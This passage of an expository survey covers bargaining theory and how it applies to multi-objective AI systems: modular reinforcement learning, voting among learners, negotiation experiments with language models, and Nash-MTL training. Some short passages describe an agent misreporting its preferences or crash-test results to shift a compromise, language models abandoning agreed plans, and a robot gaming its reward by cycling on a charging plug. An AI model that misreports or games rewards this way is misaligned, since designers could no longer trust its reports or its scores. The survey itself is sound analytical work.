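*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) established this link for two versions of the game, one in which the players are impatient and one in which talks may break down after each refusal. In both, the agreement approaches the Nash solution as the impatience or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible. The table also covers the second version if δ is the probability that talks continue and a breakdown leaves both agents with 0.

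The result gives a reason to expect the Nash solution from agents that bargain this way, but only if they are equally patient. Suppose two players divide a pie, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8. The more patient player gets 71% when proposing first and 64% when the other proposes first. A safety agent trained to care about the distant future would gain the same kind of advantage over a speed agent trained on short trips, although its patience doesn't measure how much people value safety.

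Rubinstein's players agree immediately, because they know each other's preferences and can work out which offers the other will accept. Real negotiations often drag on, and Rasmusen has proposed a model in which delay occurs. Each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that talks break down. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough.

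### Why good deals can fail

When the players do not know each other's preferences, even a deal that would benefit both can fail. Suppose a seller owns something that is worth either 0 or 4 to the seller, and either 1 or 5 to a buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. A sale would create a gain in three of the four cases:

| | Buyer's value is 1 | Buyer's value is 5 |
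|---|---|---|
| **Seller's value is 0** | Gain of 1 | Gain of 5 |
| **Seller's value is 4** | No gain | Gain of 1 |

Suppose an item is worth 0 to the seller and either 1 or 5 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the seller doesn't know which. The seller names a price, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. Asking for 1 guarantees a sale, but asking for 5 succeeds half the time and brings in 2.5 on average, so the seller asks for 5. Whenever the item is worth only 1 to the buyer, they miss a deal that would have helped them both.

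A better procedure cannot save all three deals. Suppose an arbiter asks both people for their values and sets a price for each combination. A buyer whose value is 1 will pay at most 1, and a seller whose value is 4 will accept no less than 4. The remaining price, *p*, applies when a buyer whose value is 5 meets a seller whose value is 0.

This buyer could pretend to have a value of 1, which would get the item for 1 from the seller with a value of 0 and no deal with the seller with a value of 4. The average gain would be half of 4, or 2. An honest buyer averages half of (5 − *p*) plus half of (5 − 4), so *p* can be at most 2 if lying is not to do better. The seller with a value of 0 could pretend to have a value of 4 and sell for 4 half the time, which also averages 2. An honest seller averages half of 1 plus half of *p*, so *p* must be at least 3 to remove the gain from lying, and no price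 meets both conditions.

Allowing payments when no sale takes place does not help either. To keep both people honest and willing to take part, the arbiter has to give the seller at least 2 on average but can collect at most 1.75 from the buyer, so an outsider would have to supply the other 0.25.

Some cases avoid this problem. For example, if the seller's value is either 0 or 3 and the buyer's is either 1 or 4, prices of 1, 2 and 3 allow every worthwhile deal. But Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when values can lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges, no voluntary procedure can carry out every beneficial trade and give both sides a reason to be honest without outside money.

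An outside payment may not be enough to make people honest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reports an experiment in which two people bid at the same time and received a bonus if they reached a deal. A large enough bonus made truthful bids the best choice whatever the other person did, but participants kept misstating their values.

### AI agents with private values

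Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people with two kinds of artificial agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. The players cannot talk. They take turns offering some chips of one color for some of another, and the game ends after nine offers.

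The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three and received their gains in cash. Language models then played games with the same starting positions and private values, and so did Bayesian agents that Qian and colleagues programmed for the task. These agents assign probabilities to the other players' values, update those probabilities after every acceptance or refusal, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. Each group contained only one kind of player.

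To measure success, Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that would leave no player worse off than at the start. The table shows the average share of this gain that each kind of player achieved:

| | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

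GPT-4o did about as well as people but traded differently. In accepted trades with three colors, it gave 1.8 chips for each chip it received and gained 44 cents per proposal on average. People traded chips nearly one for one and gained $1.21. The Bayesian agents gained $3.17, although the other players often refused their offers.

The Bayesian agents' success may depend on how they respond to offers as well as how they make them. They accept any trade that brings an immediate gain and never refuse one to appear tougher. In the earlier example, the seller holds out for more by asking for 5. If all the agents did this, they might lose more trades.

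Private information is only one reason the players fell short of the benchmark. They had just nine offers, and if two players accepted the same one, the program chose between those players at random. Both language models also date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The benchmark comes from a single program that is given everyone's values and solves an ordinary optimization problem, so negotiation starts at a disadvantage when such a program is an option.

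### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents can fail to agree even when they know each other's values. Suppose the robot's speed agent insists on the Nash solution and demands a speed score of 0.667, while the safety agent insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and demands a safety score of 0.618. The two solutions are close together, but meeting both demands would take 105% of the budget. If incompatible demands end the talks, both agents get 0.

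Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested this problem with reinforcement learning agents. In the simpler of their two main games, two players repeatedly choose between two options and score nothing if they choose differently. One shared choice gives the higher total, while the other is better for whichever player does worse. The second game uses a grid with two kinds of coins. Players must step on one kind together to collect it, and doing so always gives the highest total but benefits one player more. The other kind belongs to a single player.

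Some of the agents started from an explicit standard of fairness, learned the joint behavior that was best by that standard, and punished a partner that departed from that behavior. One standard was the sum of both players' rewards, and the other was that sum minus a penalty for inequality. Every agent fully knew its partner's rewards.

Agents trained together cooperated well, while agents trained separately did slightly worse if they shared a standard of fairness and much worse if they did not. In the coin game, an agent that wanted more equality sometimes let the disadvantaged player take its own coin. Its partner could mistake this for cheating and punish it, although both agents were trying to be fair.

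Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. An agent that noticed its partner following a different standard switched to another one on its list instead of punishing the partner. In the simpler game, cooperation now failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either standard is easy to exploit, because it ends up following the one that a stubborn partner insists on. Each designer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents may never agree.

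Later experiments with language models have found a related problem. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models share a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each model earned points from its own projects, which needed particular combinations of resources. Each model could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceeded what the pool contained, both scored 0 for that round. Each game had four rounds.

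Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all possible pairings. The researchers used only scenarios that every model had solved alone, in a single attempt, when it could see both project lists. They also varied the degree of conflict. In the most competitive scenarios, the best joint total was about half of what the two models could have earned if each had the pool to itself.

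Pairs of identical models reached the best total in 33% of the most competitive rounds and in 70% of the rounds where their goals were fully compatible. On average, they earned 63% of the best total in the most competitive rounds and 87% in the fully compatible ones. Without messages, these averages were 18% and 57%. Pairs of different models often did better than identical ones. Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best total in the most competitive scenarios, more than either model earned with a copy of itself.

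In 12.5% of all rounds, both models ordered the same amount of a shared resource, and nearly half of these rounds missed the best total. Yao and colleagues regard the equal split as a shortcut that saves the models from finding out what each of them needs. A judge model also found that the two models had abandoned an agreed plan in 42% of the rounds in which they ordered too much. Sometimes a model ignored the division it had proposed and worked out a new one before ordering.

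Two features of the experiment make negotiation look worse than it might otherwise. The single models' perfect record results from how the researchers chose the scenarios, so it does not estimate how well one model would do on a random problem of this kind. The researchers also treated the highest equally weighted sum of points as the right answer, so a pair that gave up some points for a more equal result counted as a failure, as did a model that broke a promise to earn more for itself. Yao and colleagues leave separating mistakes from deliberate betrayal to future work, and they did not test the strongest models.

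### Inspecting the agents' values

A designer may not need an artificial agent to report its preferences. If the designer wrote the formula for the safety agent's reward, they can calculate the true scores of every candidate policy and apply the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky formula directly. False claims about preferences then have no effect, and no agent gains by holding out. This argument is convincing for systems such as the grid creature with four learners, where each reward is a few lines of code. But calculating the outcome directly also removes the negotiation, since a single agent can maximize the product of gains.

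An agent's aims are harder to inspect when the agent is a language model instructed to defend safety. The designer can read the instruction, but training may have given the model other aims, and these aren't written in a formula the designer can check. Learning agents that influence a joint decision through their reports can also learn to distort those reports, much as voters vote tactically.

Even an agent's complete reward formula does not specify how much safety a given budget buys. If only the safety agent has run the crash tests, it can report that a quarter of the budget yields a safety score of 0.25 when the true score is 0.5, and shift the compromise exactly as before. The designer can tell from the formula that the agent has a motive to lie, but needs the test records, or someone else who can check them, to learn the true score.

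The designer still has to choose a bargaining rule and a disagreement point. Stastny and colleagues' agents failed to cooperate, even though they fully knew each other's rewards, because nobody had made this choice for both of them. A designer who controls both agents can make it in advance.

Once the values are known, further discussion between the agents can do harm. Yao and colleagues ran 120 more games with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in which both models saw all the projects before they began to talk. Average earnings rose from 80% to 85% of the best total, and the models ordered too much in 8% of rounds instead of 12%. But they reached the best total no more often (50% of rounds, compared with 53%) and abandoned agreed plans about as often as before. When they had settled on a plan that could be improved, they repeated it unchanged 47% of the time, up from 23%. A designer who has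 both project lists could instead give them to one model and ask for the best joint plan.

That option is less reliable when the agents work for different owners. Two companies whose agents negotiate a contract may not let each other inspect those agents. They could send their values to a shared program that calculates the Nash solution, but each company would decide what to send, so the incentive to misreport would pass from the agents to their owners.

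## Reinforcement learning with a separate learner for each objective

In reinforcement learning, the program that runs several objective-specific agents can often read their preferences directly, so the agents have no opportunity to misreport them. The preferences take the form of Q-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is an estimate of the total discounted reward an agent will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows some policy. In Q-learning, a common way to learn these values, the agent takes an action, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new situation *s*′. It then moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) a little towards

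*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum covers every action *b* available in the new situation.

When several learners control one agent, each learner has Q-values for its own reward, and the learners often favor different actions. Researchers have tried giving control to one learner at a time, adding the learners' Q-values, and giving the learners a limited number of votes to cast.

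### The learner with the most to lose

W-learning, which dates from a 1995 technical report, gives control to the learner that would lose most without it. Each learner proposes the action it rates highest and a number, *W*, and the program carries out the action with the highest *W*. When a learner's action is not chosen, its *W* moves towards the difference between the reward it expected from that action and the reward it received. In a given situation, the same learner stays in control once its *W* is higher than the loss it causes any other learner.

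Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the rule with two learners that have these Q-values:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First learner | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Second learner | 0 | 0.9 |

If the program chose the action with the highest single Q-value, it would take action 1 and the second learner would get nothing. Under W-learning, the first learner would lose 0.1 if the other chose the action, and the second would lose 0.9, so the program takes action 2. This also gives the higher total, 1.9 instead of 1.1.

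With more learners, W-learning can miss the highest total because it chooses an action based only on the largest single loss. Suppose one learner would lose 5 under action 2, and two others would lose 3 each under action 1. The program takes action 1, so the learners lose 6 in total instead of 5.

Humphrys tested W-learning on a simulated house robot that had to pick up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and recharge. A single Q-learner trained on an overall score averaged 6.3 points per 100 steps, less than the 8.6 points of a hand-written program with fixed priorities. Eight learners under W-learning averaged 13.4. A faster variant, in which the program calculates each learner's loss directly from its Q-values, reached 18.2. When the learner with the highest Q-value chose the action, the robot scored 15.3.

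The comparison was far from equal. The single learner had to handle 1.2 million possible situations, which required neural networks. In the basic version of W-learning, each learner observed only what was relevant to its own task, so it had to handle at most 30 situations. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates found so far, also tuned the eight learners' reward sizes. It tested about 60 combinations in each of about 30 generations and evaluated each combination by the overall score.

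That search also shows that someone still has to define a good overall result when the learners are separate. An early version of the score gave a full point for each arrival at the charging plug. Humphrys reports in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that the search found a robot that jumped in and out of the plug nonstop and averaged 29.6 points. The sizes of the learners' rewards also matter, for the same reason that units matter in a weighted sum. If the wall-following learner could earn 1 and all the others only 0.001, the robot would spend its time standing next to a wall.

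### Adding Q-values

The program can instead add up all the learners' Q-values for each action and take the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that this leads to the best policy for the summed reward if each learner uses a method called Sarsa. In Sarsa, a learner moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

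where *a*′ is the action the body actually takes next. This is called on-policy learning, because the values describe the policy that the body really follows.

The result follows from the fact that all the learners experience the same actions. Under the shared policy, the first learner's Q-value is the expected discounted total of the first reward, and the second learner's is the expected discounted total of the second reward. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

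*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *Q* belongs to a single learner whose reward is *r*₁ + *r*₂. The same addition works for every update during training. If the learners store their values in tables, use the same discount factor and learning rate, and start from matching values, the two designs choose the same action at every step. Adding Q-values this way is another method of maximizing a weighted sum, so it misses the same compromises.

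The result does not hold for Q-learning, because it computes each learner's values as if that learner will control every later step. Suppose a creature can walk to a spot with 6 units of food and 6 units of water, or to a fork where one path leads to 10 units of food and the other to 10 units of water. Ignoring discounting, the spot is worth 12 in total and the fork is worth 10, because the creature can take only one path. But the food learner and the water learner each value the fork at 10, as if the creature will take the path that learner prefers. These values add up to 20, so the creature walks to the fork. With Sarsa, the learners' values are based on the path the creature actually takes, so their values for the fork add up to 10.

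*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) reports this error, known as the illusion of control, in a simulated moral dilemma. A runaway trolley was about to hit several people. The agent could stop it by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but first it had to lie to a guard. The utilitarian learner's reward depended only on how many people were harmed. The deontological learner, which represented rule-based ethics, was penalized for lying and much more heavily for pushing the man.

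With Q-learning, the agent often lied to the guard and then left the man alone, so it broke a rule without saving anyone. The utilitarian learner had strongly favored the lie because its Q-values were calculated as if it would also decide the next step, but the other learner then outvoted it. Under a version of Sarsa, the agent almost never lied and then left the man alone.

If adding Q-values only reproduces what a single learner does, any practical benefit has to come from easier learning. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner that tracks all three has 25³ = 15,625 arrangements to learn about. A learner that tracks only the rabbit and the food, or only the rabbit and the wolf, has 25² = 625. The paper cites earlier work in which added Q-values beat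 a single learner on this task.

This saving can make the values less accurate. The rabbit's next move depends on both the food and the wolf, so a learner that observes only the wolf cannot fully predict how close the wolf will get.

### Four needs in one body

Dulberg and colleagues also added Q-values in their experiment with a creature that must keep four internal stores near a target. Their learners used neural networks and Q-learning, so the equivalence with a single learner does not apply and the two designs could behave differently. Over-optimism was probably a minor problem because the discount factor was 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

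Every store started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and lost 0.004 per step. The creature had one run of 30,000 steps to learn to look after itself, with no restarts. The monolithic agent was one network with 1,024 units per hidden layer, and the modular agent was four networks with 500 units per hidden layer, so both agents had the same number of parameters.

The first test varied how much the agents explored. Every move was random at first, and the share of random moves then fell to 1% over a period that ranged from 1 to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with any of them. Even when random moves fell to 1% after a single step, the modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents.

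Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner's actions help the others explore. While the creature walks towards food, the learner responsible for water gets observations from places its own actions would not have led to.

In the second test, the researchers fixed one store at 20 halfway through the run, at step 15,000, regardless of what the creature did. The networks had never encountered that level. They ran each design 50 times. Before the change, the monolithic agent overshot the target levels and then settled. Afterwards, the modular agent kept the other three stores steady, but the monolithic agent's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

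The monolithic agent's reward formula, with its fourth powers, may explain much of this difference. Suppose one store is 1 unit off target and the rest are on target. Correcting it normally earns a reward of 1. But a store fixed at 20 is 15 units off, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If the program kept this store in the formula, the same correction would lower the measure only from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002. The modular agent's rewards for the other stores would not change, because each depends on a single store. A monolithic agent trained on the sum of the four separate rewards would not have this problem, so testing one would show how much of the difference comes from the formula.

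The 2023 follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, found similar advantages in a wider range of simulations, including worlds that changed over time. It attributes the modular agents' robustness to their built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations of the task.

Both advantages concern learning. The learners did not bargain, and the researchers had already set the value of food relative to water when they wrote the rewards and the addition rule.

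### Voting with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman came closer to testing the choice of compromise, because some of their learners competed for influence. They treated moral theories as objectives and gave each a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. The theories' scores had no common unit, so the researchers looked for rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores.

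Under the first rule, Nash voting, every theory starts an episode with the same budget. At each step, each theory casts votes for or against each action, which uses up its budget. The program multiplies each theory's votes by that theory's credence, adds them up for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory has its own neural network, which learns to vote in whatever way earns that theory the most reward. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, and the method has no direct connection to the Nash bargaining solution.

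In the second rule, variance voting, the theories do not choose their votes. The program calculates a total for each action *a* from the theories' Q-values:

Σ *C*ᵢ(*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*))/σᵢ.

Here *C*ᵢ is a theory's credence, μᵢ(*s*) is the average of its Q-values over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how far its Q-values typically spread around that average. Because σᵢ is measured across all the situations the agent meets, a theory's votes are stronger when the choice of action matters more than usual under that theory. If the spreads stay constant, this is a weighted sum with weights *C*ᵢ/σᵢ, and by Russell and Zimdars's result a single Sarsa learner would behave the same way.

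The experiments used small grid versions of trolley problems. In the simplest, the trolley will hit *X* people, with *X* between 1 and 10, unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, inaction scores −*X* and diversion scores −1. Under deontology, only harm the agent causes counts, so inaction scores 0 and diversion scores −1.

Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. Each theory's agent used all its votes on the one decision, since leftover votes were worthless. When an episode contained two decisions and the agents did not know the stakes of the second, they learned to save votes if the stakes of the first were low, so the outcome depended somewhat on the stakes.

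Variance voting responded to the stakes in both cases. Suppose each episode consists of this one decision and *X* is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 10. The typical spread is then 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. If *X* is 10, diversion leads by 9/2.6 = 3.5 under utilitarianism, and inaction leads by 1/0.5 = 2 under deontology. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley. If *X* is 4, diversion leads by only 3/2.6 = 1.2 under utilitarianism, which is less than inaction's lead of 2 under deontology, so the agent does nothing.

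A second dilemma had a natural compromise:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man onto the tracks | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but for large *X* it comes close to the best result for both. Apart from a few stray results, Nash voting never chose it, because the theory with the higher credence could always outvote the other and get its first choice. Variance voting chose diversion when the credences were similar.

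The Nash bargaining solution would also choose the compromise if the theories had equal credence. Suppose *X* is 10 and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score in the table, −10 and −4. Pushing then gives the two theories gains of 9 and 0, diverting gives 8 and 3, and doing nothing gives 0 and 4. The products of these gains are 0, 24 and 0, and choosing at random between actions cannot raise the product above 24. Competing for votes can therefore miss a compromise that a bargaining rule would choose from the same scores.

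Ecoffet and Lehman blame tactical voting for part of the problem. When they trained the networks without revealing which theory the opponent represented, the agent occasionally chose the compromise.

Nash voting was also often unstable. In one test with two of these three-way dilemmas in a row, the results kept changing during training, and it is unclear whether an equilibrium exists. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. When the results did not settle, they picked whichever of 20 snapshots they thought best represented the equilibrium. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these problems can occur than of how common they are.

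Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that an action the agent never takes can change its choice. When the researchers added a doomsday action that utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10, the agent never chose it but chose inaction more often. In the single-decision example, the new action raises the typical spread from 2.6 to about 140 for utilitarianism and from 0.5 to 4.5 for deontology. With ten people on the track, diversion now leads by 9/140 = 0.06 under utilitarianism, while inaction leads by 1/4.5 = 0.22 under deontology, so the agent lets the trolley hit them. The chemical tests on rats affected the grant-maker's choice in a similar way when they counted towards the disagreement point. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

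### No arbiter can meet every condition

These flaws are hard to avoid. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, adapted Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting to learners that share a body. As Simpkins and Isbell summarize the result, no rule for choosing among three or more actions can meet all of these conditions:

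- It works for any set of learners.
- If every learner prefers the same action, the rule chooses that action.
- The choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one learner's Q-values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- No single learner always gets its way.

W-learning and adding Q-values both violate the fourth condition, because a learner with larger rewards has more influence. Variance voting meets the fourth condition but violates the third, as the doomsday action shows. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proof, that Nash voting meets the third condition but can fail the second.

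The fourth condition makes the key assumption that the sizes of different learners' scores cannot be compared. This is reasonable when different programmers wrote the learners or when the objectives are as different as speed and safety. But if all the rewards are in a common unit, such as euros, the arbiter can add the Q-values, which meets the other four conditions. The Nash bargaining solution also avoids the contradiction, by giving the arbiter a disagreement point from which to measure each learner's gains.

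Simpkins and Isbell respond by dropping the last condition. They add an arbiter with its own reward, which learns which learner to follow in each situation. The arbiter does not use the learners' Q-values, so the units of those values do not matter.

They tested this in the rabbit's world. One learner earned 1 for finding food and lost 0.1 at each step without food. The other lost 1 when the wolf caught the rabbit and earned 0.1 whenever it did not. The arbiter received 1 for food, 0 for being caught and 0.5 for any other step. When the researchers multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, the agent that added the learners' Q-values settled at a lower score than before. The agent with the arbiter did as well as before, which was about as well as the adding agent had done with the original rewards.

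This test favored the arbiter because its reward was the score that the researchers used to judge both systems. The agent that added Q-values never received that score as a reward. The experiment still shows that an arbiter can work with learners whose rewards use different units, which helps programmers who want to reuse those learners.

The arbiter still needs a combined reward. Someone has to decide that finding food is worth twice as much as an uneventful step, and this decision now determines the compromise. The arbiter can also only choose actions that at least one learner ranks first, so it could never divert the trolley in the three-way dilemma, where one theory ranks pushing first and the other ranks doing nothing first.

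### Recent comparisons

Most of these methods predate 2022, and several of the tests used small grids. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, tested a more modern method related to W-learning. In their main example, a robot delivers food to cats in a shelter. Requests appear at unpredictable times and disappear if a cat wanders off. Each request has its own policy, whose only objective is to feed that cat. At regular intervals the policies bid for control, and the highest bidder steers the robot for the next few steps.

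A policy could win every auction by always bidding the maximum, so bidding reduces a policy's reward. In one version this penalty applies only to the winner, and in the other it applies to every bidder. Shabadi and Mallik define a policy's control gain as the difference between its expected reward if it wins and its lowest expected reward if another policy wins. For the version that penalizes only the winner, they prove that the policy with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids, provided that the maximum bid is high enough and the policy's control gain is sufficiently larger than the next largest. The penalty thus gives each policy an incentive to bid according to what it has at stake, which W-learning measured directly.

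The auction system earned substantially more total reward than single agents trained with proximal policy optimization, both on the cat task and on two Atari games. Some of the single agents were rewarded only for completing goals, while others received one of several kinds of combined reward for progress. Some of the auction system's advantage may come from clearer training signals, since it is much easier to reward a policy for getting closer to one cat than to write a progress reward for all the cats at once. The designers can also add another copy of the same policy when a new request arrives, without retraining.

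These tasks avoid the hardest part of choosing a compromise because all the objectives are of the same kind. One fed cat counts as much as another, so the total number of fed cats is a sensible measure of success. Even by that measure, giving control to the policy with the most at stake may not be best, for the same reason as under W-learning. The robot could pass up two fairly urgent requests in one direction to serve a single more urgent request in the other.

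Dividing control can also make a system worse. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) examines the maintenance of a system with four parts. A separate agent decided when to inspect or repair each part, and all the agents shared a single reward. The system was small enough for the researchers to calculate a nearly optimal central policy for comparison. When the system needed all four parts to work, the separate agents did 0.3% worse than this policy on average. When any one working part was enough, the average gap rose to 10.3%, and even the best method did 6.3% worse.

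When a system has backup parts, whether a repair is worthwhile depends on what the other agents are repairing. Bhustali and colleagues show in a simplified version of this problem that adding up a separate value for each agent's own action can lead to poor decisions. This is consistent with Russell and Zimdars, whose learners all evaluate the same action of a single agent. The loss comes from dividing the actions among agents, which a system with a separate learner for each objective does not have to do.

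*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) examines when training a separate learner for each objective is worthwhile. It introduces a measure of how strongly objectives conflict and a method that trains several policies instead of one. It reports that its methods learn from less data and are more robust in tests on language models and robots.

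Some of the benefits may not require separate agents. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* trains a single robot policy but keeps a separate value estimate for each reward, and resolves conflicts between the rewards each time it updates the policy.

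## Using a bargaining rule to train a single model

A designer can also train a single model and use a bargaining rule to combine the objectives at each training step. Training a neural network means changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. Each objective has a gradient, the direction of change that improves that objective fastest. The faster the improvement, the longer the gradient. When the gradients point in different directions, the program needs a rule for combining them into one update. Adding them is the same as training on the plain sum of the objectives.

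*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) uses the Nash solution instead. Its method, Nash-MTL, is for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, such as labeling the objects in a picture and estimating their distance.

### One training step

Nash-MTL treats each objective as a bargainer. The objective's gain from an update is the inner product of its gradient and the update: multiply the matching entries and add the results. For a small update, this is approximately how much the objective improves. Each step of training then works as follows:

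1. Calculate the gradient *g*ᵢ of every objective.
2. Make a table of the inner products of all pairs of gradients. An entry is positive if a step along one gradient also helps the other objective, and negative if the two conflict. The diagonal holds the squared lengths.
3. Find positive weights αᵢ so that αᵢ(α₁ *g*ᵢ·*g*₁ + α₂ *g*ᵢ·*g*₂ + …) = 1 for every objective *i*.
4. Change the parameters in the direction α₁*g*₁ + α₂*g*₂ + ….

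The bracketed term in the third step is the objective's gain from the update, so each weight equals 1 divided by that gain. The weights that produce any Nash solution on a convex frontier have the same form.

Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradient for speed is (10, 0) and the gradient for safety is (−3, 4). The table of inner products is:

| | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 100 | −30 |
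| **Safety** | −30 | 25 |

The weights must satisfy α₁(100α₁ − 30α₂) = 1 and α₂(25α₂ − 30α₁) = 1, which gives α₁ = 0.158 and α₂ = 0.316. Safety counts twice as much as speed because its gradient is half as long. For updates of length 1, the gains are:

| Rule | Update | Gain in speed | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.868, 0.496) | 8.68 | −0.62 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.447, 0.894) | 4.47 | 2.24 |

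The plain sum makes the robot less safe, while Nash-MTL improves both objectives. If an engineer reported safety on a scale ten times larger, the safety gradient would become (−30, 40), but its weight in Nash-MTL would fall to a tenth, so the update would stay the same.

With two objectives, as Navon and colleagues point out, Nash-MTL amounts to dividing each gradient by its length and adding the results. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same update. Once both gradients have length 1, the two objectives are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency alone determine the update.

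With three or more objectives, the weights also depend on the angles between the gradients. Suppose three gradients have length 1, two of them point in almost the same direction, and the third is at right angles to both. Each of the similar pair gets a weight of about 0.71 and the third gets 1, because a step along either of the similar gradients also improves the other's objective. The pair's combined weight is about 1.41, so a designer can increase an objective's influence by splitting it into two similar ones.

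*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) adds a preference weight for each task, which works like an exponent in the generalized Nash solution. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses Nash bargaining to merge a single model's experts, the specialized subnetworks that handle different inputs.

### No update as the disagreement point

In Nash-MTL, the disagreement point is no update, which leaves the parameters unchanged and gives every objective a gain of 0. This choice is less arbitrary than most fallbacks for a whole policy, because it is what happens if the program does nothing, and nobody has to invent a factory setting or a worst case. It also means that every objective improves at each step, provided that the gradients are accurate and the step is small enough.

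But the disagreement point moves with every step, so the final compromise depends on where training starts and need not be the Nash solution for the final outcome. Suppose the robot with a fixed budget has two parameters, the shares it spends on speed and on safety, and both start at almost 0. Each gradient affects only one share, so Nash-MTL raises both shares equally until the robot spends half its budget on each. It ends at (0.5, 0.707), whereas the Nash solution for a disagreement point of (0, 0) is (0.667, 0.577). If the robot starts with 0.6 on speed and almost nothing on safety, it ends at (0.8, 0.447).

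Navon and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that training approaches a Pareto stationary point. At such a point, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so no small step can improve every objective. If each task's loss (its measure of error) is convex in the parameters, the point is also Pareto optimal.

One test of Nash-MTL trained a single network to predict 11 properties in QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 molecules. On average, its results were 62% worse than those of a separate network for each property. Minimizing the plain sum of the losses gave results 178% worse than the separate networks, and minimizing their product, 78% worse. The product ignores how the gradients interact but, like Nash-MTL, does not depend on units, so most of Nash-MTL's advantage over the plain sum on this test seems to come from removing the effect of units.

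In a simulation where one model learned ten robot tasks, such as opening a window, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for an ordinary shared model and 90% for ten separate models. Nash-MTL took 41 seconds per training episode instead of 7, because it needs a separate gradient for every task. Recalculating the task weights only once every 100 steps reduced the time to 8 seconds and the success rate to 87%.

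### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as a target

Choosing among finished designs avoids this dependence on the path of training. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019) do this in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, for problems where each test takes a lot of time or computation, such as choosing the settings for a large neural network. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the designs tested so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next design to test.

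With four or more objectives, hardly any design beats another on all of them, so the Pareto frontier becomes too large to map with a limited number of tests. Even a complete map would leave the user to choose among a huge number of compromises. Binois and colleagues therefore search only for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the efficient design that gives every objective the same fraction of its possible gain. If no such design exists, they look for the efficient design whose lowest fraction is highest. They choose each test to reduce uncertainty about where the solution lies. They applied the method to four problems with four to nine objectives.

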